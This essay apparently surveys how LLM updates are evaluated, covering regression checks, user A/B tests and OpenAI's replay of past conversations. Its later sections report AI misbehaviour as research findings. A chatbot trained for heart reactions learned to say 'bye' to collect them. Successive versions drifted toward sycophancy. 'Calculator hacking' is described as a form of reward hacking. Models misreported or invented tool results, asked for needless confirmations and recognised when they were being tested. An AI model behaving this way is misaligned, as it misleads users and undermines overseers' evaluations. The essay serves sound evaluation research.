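Cacioli also found that Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 on average but worse at physics, and that Qwen3 was better than Qwen2.5 on average but worse at law.

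*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so averaging several runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. But pooling repeated runs as if each contained new questions overstates the evidence. If the 530 broken and 470 repaired items from the earlier example recurred in each of ten runs, pooling would give counts of 5,300 and 4,700, and the p-value would fall from 0.03 to about one in a billion without any new evidence.

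Kübler and colleagues avoid this by averaging each question's results first. They then swap the two versions' averages at random, question by question, and count how often this produces a loss as large as the one observed. They tried this on gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per question. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000 lowered its accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the test easily detected the drop. Repeating the whole evaluation with no change to the model moved the score by less than half a point.

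The grader also has to stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the grader, and 27.3% of the selections in the top-ranked 30% changed. Between two runs of GPT-5.5, 18.2% changed, so the new version accounted for only about nine percentage points of the difference. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), each of five updates to model graders changed how severely they marked essays, in no consistent direction. A developer who changes graders should therefore re-mark both versions' answers with the new one rather than compare new marks with old.

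### Tools for routine checks

Several tools are meant to make these comparisons a routine step before release. Alteron, the tool that blocked a more accurate classifier because stray spaces changed its answers, stores a fixed set of altered inputs and runs every new version on them. Hossain and colleagues tested it on four successive versions of a text classifier: the original, a retrained one, a smaller one trained to imitate it, and a quantized one. In 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The switch to the smaller model caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one.

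All 16 came from superficial changes such as typing errors, spacing and capital letters, and none from tests of meaning, such as adding a negation. This was a pilot with small, older models, and it cannot show how many regressions the tool missed. Alteron also measures the effect of altered inputs only on examples that both versions originally classified correctly. This separates fragility from ordinary error but excludes every negative flip on the original inputs, which a developer would need to count separately. In a small user study, seven of eight participants could identify from the report which test had blocked the release.

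Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrote *Test Before You Deploy* for companies that build products on somebody else's model. They suggest that such a company write down what its product needs, group its tests by type of risk, and refuse an update that fails in any group, even if it does well in the others. For a programming assistant, the requirements might be that at least 95% of database code passes its tests, that every structured output has a valid format, and that no code violates security rules.

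Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times and entering them by hand through the web interface. Code for databases and logging in stayed fairly stable, but the output often changed on tasks that required a strict data format. Some comparisons were between small and large models, so they were not updates in the usual sense. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the servers, but they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so ordinary variation could explain the failure.

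The trial shows that a small company could set up such a check, but not how well it would protect the company. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition and have no measure of how much behaviour their prompts cover. Even if 25 independent prompts produced no security violations, the true violation rate could still be about 11%.

Zhou recommends adding past failures to the stored tests and checking for broken requirements, such as weaker refusals or leaked private data, without requiring identical wording. But even a large developer can run too narrow a set of tests, as Anthropic did when its internal tests did not catch the problem with a length limit.

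### The apparent collapse of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, one of which was to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The result appeared to confirm what many users already suspected, that OpenAI had made the model worse.

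The original test contained only primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. This explains why the March version scored high on the original test and the June version scored low. They concluded that both versions were guessing and neither was any good at the task.

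Chen and colleagues later published a corrected test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The table uses the answers they reported and separates primes from composites.

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version gave wrong answers to at least 476 questions about primes that the earlier version had answered correctly, and correct answers to at least 147 questions about composites that the earlier version had got wrong. Its total score was still much lower than the earlier version's, and was about what a model would get by always answering "composite".

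The March version looks more competent on the corrected test than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the composites differed. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so none could be identified as composite from its last digit. The two teams also disagreed about GPT-4's reasoning on 19,997, in which it listed every prime it needed to check and then stated that none divided the number. Chen and colleagues presented this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the model had not written out any of the divisions.

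A large change in behaviour remained after the correction. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step, but the June version mostly ignored this, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap came from how the two versions responded to the instruction.

The programming results changed even more when reanalysed. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. The new version wrote better programs but broke any software that ran its output unchanged. Chishti and colleagues still cite the fall to 10%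 as an example of drift, without mentioning the rise to 70%.

Chen and colleagues also compared each version with itself on at least one task, an opinion survey. About 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When they repeated the survey on the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance could not account for most of the difference between versions.

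The study therefore established that the two versions behaved very differently on these prompts, but not that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because a model may still be able to do something that a particular prompt no longer brings out. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model had become worse at following instructions, but they could not establish the cause because nobody outside OpenAI could see what had changed in training. Narayanan and Kapoor also stressed that the distinction between ability and behaviour does little to help users. A company whose prompts stop working has to rewrite them either way, and at the time OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

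### How much a broken item matters

Some failures in a regression check make no difference to users. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied systems that search for relevant passages and then have a model answer from them. After one change of search method, 143 questions lost the relevant passage from their top ten results. In 119 of those cases, the model had already been answering wrongly with the passage available. In the other 24, it had been answering correctly, and every answer became wrong. Counting lost passages would therefore have overstated the number of newly wrong answers about sixfold.

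Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, contrast a badly rewritten meeting note with an unauthorised action on a customer's account. An accuracy score and McNemar's test both count these errors equally. Abbas and colleagues propose subtracting the expected cost of failures from the value of the work a system completes, and setting fixed limits on harms too serious to price.

Each test item also counts the same, however often people ask similar questions. One of the 50 items that broke in the first example might represent a question that 10,000 people ask every day, while some of the 60 repaired items might represent questions that hardly anyone asks. The new version could then score higher but give users more wrong answers.

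## What A/B tests on users measure

An A/B test uses the requests users would have made anyway, so common requests automatically carry more weight, unlike in a regression check. It also shows how users react to the answers, which a check on stored questions cannot do. But the company still has to choose which reactions to count and for how long.

### What random assignment establishes

A company might want to know how a new chatbot version affects the number of days a week on which people use it. Each person has two possible results, one with the old version and one with the new, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, write the average effect as

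E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the new version, Y(0) is the same person's outcome with the old one, and E means the average over everyone.

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this average. If chance alone decides who gets which version, the two groups differ only by chance in age, occupation and everything else. The old-version group therefore shows roughly what the other group would have done without the change. If people use the old version on an average of 3.0 days a week and the new one on 3.1, the estimated effect is 0.1 days. This assumes that one person's version does not affect another person's behaviour, which is more plausible for private chats than for a social network.

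Comparing usage before and after a launch is much less reliable than an A/B test. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, gives the example of a model whose coding score rises by 12% and whose users become 15% more active after release. An advertising campaign, press coverage or a busy season around the launch could also explain the increase in activity. Tribbia, who works at Google, also says that updates commonly pass a full set of offline benchmarks and then show no benefit in a live A/B test.

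Some companies hope to save time by using language models in place of users in A/B tests. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, call such tests correct "only by assumption", while tests on people are correct "by design". When they tried the idea on archived experiments from the website Upworthy, the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Adjusting the responses to match human data closed the gap. But a company cannot know whether the adjustment still works for a new kind of change without testing that change on people.

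One important limit of A/B tests, even when people take part, is that they estimate only the combined effect of all the changes in a version. If an update makes a chatbot faster, friendlier and more willing to search the web, the extra 0.1 days could come from any of these changes. Separating their effects would require more test groups, each with only some of the changes.

The other limit is that a test does not detect effects on outcomes the company does not measure. If the new version gives worse tax advice, its users will file worse tax returns, but a log of return visits will not show this. The estimate of 0.1 days would still be correct. Similarly, GPT-4o's test users may really have liked the flattering version.

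### How many messages a test needs

Many of the reactions that companies count are rare. If users leave a heart on 0.1% of a chatbot's messages and an update raises the rate by a tenth, to 0.11%, the difference is one extra heart in 10,000 messages. The usual formula for the number of messages needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0011, n is about 1.6 million.

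The number is so large because random variation can easily hide a small difference in rare events. With 1.64 million messages each, the old version would get about 1,640 hearts and the new one about 1,804. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 59, so a gap of 164 is 2.8 standard deviations, as the formula requires. With a tenth as many messages, the test would detect the same rise only about 14% of the time. Detecting a 1% rise instead of a 10% rise would take about 158 million messages per group.

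These figures assume that every message is independent, but some people leave hearts often and most never do. The design effect used earlier for reworded test questions applies here too. If each person sends ten messages and the correlation between one person's reactions is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the test needs about 2.4 million messages per group. Analysts can account for this correlation by resampling whole users when they calculate the margin of error, as Tribbia does with weekly usage data.

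### Training a chatbot to win hearts

The 0.1% rate comes from Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to train it on signals from ordinary users instead of paid annotators. They chose the heart (Meta's "love reaction") partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because happy users both leave hearts and come back.

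Han and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts when each version went to live users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the score a useful offline evaluation. They suggest using it, alongside other checks, to stop releases that users would like less. They found long-term signals such as retention (whether people keep coming back) much harder to predict.

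None of the ten versions had been trained to get hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in how heavily the reward weighted predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
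| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on annotators' preferences. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. A 16% fall in helpfulness is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction of a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version apparently learned to say goodbye because doing so earned hearts. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" turn after turn. At the rates in the table, a million replies from this version would get about 280 more hearts than a million from the baseline, and would contain "bye" about 20,800 more times.

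Because the three versions were otherwise trained alike, the test shows that the extra weight on hearts caused the rise, but not which change in the replies users were rewarding. Han and colleagues read samples and ran a sentiment classifier, and concluded that the main change was a more cheerful tone. The length of replies hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals, so more training on its scores would do little to improve accuracy.

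The result for the moderate version is also less certain than it looks. Each group received about a million prompts, and the 95% interval for the 9.7% rise ran from about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treated every prompt as independent, but a design effect of only 1.17 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The 28% rise would remain clearly significant after a correction of that size.

### Seven-day tests of chat characters

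*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Meta team developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, meaning how much people used the characters. After the public launch in July 2024, it released eight versions and A/B tested each for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

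The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is based on the share of days when a person engaged with the product, and depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged. Seven of the eight versions improved both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth, the average number of messages per person who engages, can mislead because it leaves out everyone who did not engage. If 50 people send 20 messages each, the average is 20. If a new version keeps all of them and attracts ten more people who send two messages each, the average falls to 1,020 / 60 = 17, although nobody sent fewer messages. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the version affects who gets counted.

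V12 was the exception, and an influx of light users is unlikely to explain it, because depth fell by 2.9% while breadth rose by only 0.05%. Its offline scores had looked unusually good. The team used reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer, both to train the chatbot and to evaluate it. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated V12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, when successful versions usually scored 50% to 65%, but on prompts from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time.

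Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted: it had learned to raise its reward-model score in ways that people did not like. Emoji use had also risen sharply in V11 and V12. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning and keeps the preference rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions again increased engagement. The 65% limit is based mainly on one failure, so it may not suit another product, but the case shows why a live test is worth running after a good offline result.

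It is harder to say why the successful versions worked. V10 could send pictures without being asked, and breadth rose by 2.1%, but it also had other improvements. Some changes would have pleased almost anyone, such as the drop in unnecessary refusals on prompts from real users, from more than 20% to less than 5% over the project. But V7 scored 50.5% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model the team used as its baseline. People chatting with a fictional character may not care about maths, so an engagement test would probably not detect the loss.

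The seven-day tests also can't show whether the gains lasted. Total engagement grew over the period, but the team says model updates do not account for all of it.

### How often long-run effects reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities on whether short A/B tests are misleading. Most did not think reversals were a common problem, where a change helps at first and harms later, or the other way round. They thought published accounts exaggerate the danger because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

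Effects often change in size over time. A Pinterest feature that put badges on the app raised daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but by only 2.5% later. A company might still launch it, although a 2.5% gain may not justify the same cost as a 7% gain.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They studied 1,098 test groups in experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used each person's first 14 days of data to predict that person's average outcome over 63 days. Conclusions based on these predictions matched those from the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

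That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed just as often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the two-week prediction, 79% also qualified on the two-month result. The prediction identified 65% of all the changes that qualified at two months, but none of the changes it identified for launch proved significantly harmful at that point.

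Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still worthwhile despite the launches they miss. To make up for those launches, Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests, and cutting the length from two months to two weeks could let it run up to 300% more. This reasoning works for a company that wants as many improvements as possible, but it is less persuasive if one bad launch can do serious harm.

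### Clickbait, tabloid videos and worse search results

Even the experts who considered reversals rare made an exception for changes to the quality or relevance of content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of randomly chosen users. Dropping the rules against clickbait and pages full of advertising had the largest effect. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

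YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it reduced the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group, so a test that ended at three weeks would have wrongly counted against the change.

The search engine Bing deliberately showed some users less relevant results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users worked harder at rewording their queries to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that counted queries might at first have taken the increase as a sign that users liked the results.

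Effects on retention appear especially slowly. Experts at the workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows exponentially towards that size, a seven-day test would capture only 1 − 0.5^(7/30) ≈ 15% of it. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 40 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

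### How far this applies to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues say chatbots may have a similar problem, but none of the long-run cases they list involves a chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from feeds, video, search and advertising, and they say systematic public evidence is scarce even in those areas. Companies also tend to stop tests with very good or very bad early results, so the experiments that last long enough to study are not typical.

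The exception for content quality probably matters more for chatbots than for most products, because retraining a chatbot changes nearly everything it writes, whereas changing the colour of a button leaves the content alone. People may enjoy flattery, like clickbait, before they notice its harm. A chatbot that gives incomplete answers could also get people to send more messages, as the degraded version of Bing did, and this might register as progress on a measure of depth.

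How long users take to discover a bad answer probably depends on the task. A programmer learns within minutes that a program does not run, so a week of return visits may be a good measure of coding quality. Someone who follows bad advice about a marriage or an investment may not discover the mistake for years, and may never blame the chatbot. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. A person who opens a chatbot on one random day a month has about a 23% chance of appearing in a seven-day test.

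### Whether A/B testing selects for retention

A/B tests may also influence how models develop. If a company repeatedly tests several candidates, launches the one whose users return most often and builds the next update on it, the process selects for whatever brings people back. This can happen even if no engineer trains the model for retention. A candidate may win because it is more accurate, but also because it agrees with people or keeps prompting them to continue.

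A weak preference for flattery can add up over many updates. In an invented example, a company tests five candidates for each update. Flattery varies at random among them and has a correlation of 0.3 with measured retention. The best of five random values is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the best retention would be about 0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one. After ten such updates, the total would be 3.5 standard deviations. No single step would look alarming, though a good sycophancy test before release could stop the drift.

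The GPT-4o update partly fits this pattern. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the winner, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The A/B test helped to select a flattering candidate, though OpenAI traced the flattery itself to training. The version OpenAI restored afterwards may have had a milder form of the same fault, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

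Experiments on people also suggest that flattery can increase return visits. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic answers became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and were more likely to say they would use the model again. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual return visits.

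The best argument that retention is a reasonable measure of quality, if the company waits long enough, is that people return to useful products. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also says that OpenAI is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. A company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason to care about this. Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users.

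The Facebook and YouTube cases support the reply that the fault lies in short tests and poor proxy metrics, and that measuring retention is a partial remedy. Clickbait won at one month but lost at two years, so a company that measured two-year retention would have removed it. Meta's two studies also show that the choice of metric matters. Training for hearts produced a chatbot that ended conversations too early, while the CharacterFlywheel team selected some of its training examples by predicting whether a user would continue within ten minutes.

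Retention can also count against a stronger model for reasons unrelated to flattery. ChatGPT had a router that sent some questions to slower reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said the router reduced the number of daily users, because these models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI withdrew it for free users, though partly because the models were expensive to run. The decision may still have been right, since someone with a simple question may reasonably prefer a quick answer. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its users, who were writing software, preferred more reasoning to faster answers.

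Frequent use is much weaker evidence of benefit when people keep returning to something that harms them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and report that some users came back every day for hours. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

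Even if harmed users did leave, this might not affect a launch decision. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update drove all of them away and made everyone else 1% more likely to return, average retention would still rise, so the company would have to measure harm to this group directly.

The selection pressure is therefore real, but the argument doesn't show how strongly it has shaped current chatbots. OpenAI has committed to letting sycophancy tests and testers' doubts block a launch, which should reduce this pressure, but commercial pressure can increase it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

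### Longer tests and additional measures

The most direct way to find a delayed effect is a long-term holdout, in which a random group keeps the old version while everyone else gets the new one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms with recommender systems to run such experiments continuously, for at least 12 months each. Sigerson and colleagues add that even a few long experiments let a company check whether its short-term metrics predict what happens later.

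Keeping a holdout group on an old model would be expensive for a chatbot company, because it would have to run and support two versions. It would also have to withhold improvements from some customers, which could be unethical if the update fixed a safety fault. Holdouts often compare a whole year's updates with none, so they can show that the product got worse but not which update was responsible.

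Tribbia proposes a substitute for A/B tests when everyone gets the new model at once. Because models improve unevenly, an update might help programmers more than novelists. The method compares users of the same version according to how much the model improved at the tasks they used it for before the update. In simulated data, it recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error. With real users, it would fail if programmers' usage was already growing faster than novelists' for some other reason.

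Companies can also measure more outcomes during an ordinary A/B test. They can ask a random sample of users whether an answer helped, instead of relying on the few who leave reactions. Cunningham and colleagues report that most of the platforms at their workshop already used surveys about individual posts or videos, but ranking changes seldom moved broader measures such as well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. For a chatbot, experts could also grade a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which version wrote them. The company could then estimate the effect on accuracy as well as on heart reactions, though the accuracy estimate would cover only faults that the experts can recognise.

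## Replaying real conversations before release

An A/B test shows how a new version handles real requests, but it exposes real users to that version. OpenAI's deployment simulation gets some of the same information earlier by having the unreleased model reply to past conversations, without any user seeing the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and score its forecasts against what happened after release. They tracked a fixed list of behaviours, so their results include routine correct and incorrect forecasts, whereas postmortems cover only the failures that people noticed.

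### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave and has a record of people talking to GPT-5.2. Researchers pick user messages at random from that record. For each one, they delete everything that came after it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 reads what remains, which Williams and colleagues call a prefix, and writes one reply. The prefix still includes GPT-5.2's earlier replies, so GPT-5.4 continues a conversation that another model began.

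An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list and settle on a grader for each behaviour, which here is a prompt for a second model. OpenAI uses the share of replies that the grader flags as its forecast of how common the behaviour will be after release, so 20 flagged replies in 100,000 gives a forecast of 20 per 100,000.

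OpenAI can use these forecasts to decide whether to release the model. If the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it. They check whether the audit missed any new misbehaviour, whether each known behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists wider coverage among the method's advantages. A developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations, which takes computing power but doesn't require writing new test questions or guessing which requests will cause trouble.

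### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for the second group it also read the model's written reasoning.

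The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have influenced them. However, OpenAI did not have these improved forecasts when it released the model.

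Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was a forecast that every behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Better on direction than on rates

The method did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three updates, a behaviour covered by Challenging Prompts became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). When Williams and colleagues included the behaviours that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

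The gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model scored zero on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. This is a real weakness, but a narrower one than the headline figures suggest. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and Challenging Prompts 9, both little better than chance.

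The predicted rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 6.7 or 15.

A high correlation between forecast and actual rates is easy to get because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, invented facts occurred 322.3 times per 100,000 replies and stated evaluation awareness only 2.2 times. Across the 20 behaviours, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which require no simulation.

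The researchers had registered a stricter comparison. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the forecast's penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the observed count a lower probability. The simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall. It had a lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). This result depends on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have had the lower average if invented facts were excluded.

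The simulation had a lower penalty than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average penalty (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, although both corrections made their method look worse. Their 6 March forecasts, the only set they made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

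The table gives four forecasts that got the direction right, followed by three that did not. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
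| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best argument for the method. False reports about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A no-change forecast cannot predict such an increase, however accurate it is on average. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

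Before release, nobody knows which behaviours will change. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were that emotional reliance would become slightly less common, but it more than doubled after release. This error matters because OpenAI had already withdrawn one update for flattering its users.

### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The answer may be correct, but the user can get the impression that the model looked something up. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

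Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases. The automated audit found it when they simulated the release of GPT-5.1 in retrospect. This is encouraging because the new model could show the fault even if the old conversations did not contain it. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and the researchers accept that one success is weak evidence of how many rarer faults the audit would find.

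For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurred in 0.003% of them would be expected to appear about 20 times, and would very probably appear at least 10 times. The researchers concluded that no new misbehaviour was that common. This assumes that the audit would always catch a behaviour that appeared at least 10 times, which they did not test.

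The audit is used to find new behaviours, and the forecast to estimate how common they will be. The simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The no-change forecast of 11.0 was also too low, but only by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues traced the error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any large difference in rates had to come from the replay environment, meaning the software that generated the replies and the tools available to the model. They measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing this replay with the one on GPT-5.2's conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The two kinds of error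 multiply, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast's error.

The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that served ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is plausible, particularly for a behaviour that involves a tool, but it does not identify which difference made calculator hacking so rare in the replay. The next forecasts will be a better test of the fix.

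A developer can do part of this check before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. A large gap would show that the environment is unrealistic, but the comparison would not reveal a problem that affects only the new model.

The replay environment may also explain why the forecasts of direction were better than the forecasts of rates. Williams and colleagues predicted direction by comparing the two models' simulated rates, so a distortion that affected both models equally would cancel out. For GPT-5.1, the simulation showed harassment rising from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies. The real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4, so the simulation correctly predicted a rise but greatly underestimated the new rate.

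### Conversations that do not look like tests

Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being evaluated. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, without saying where they came from, and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. The records came from production conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests, which included programming tasks, competition maths and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

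The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a question looked like part of an exam or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

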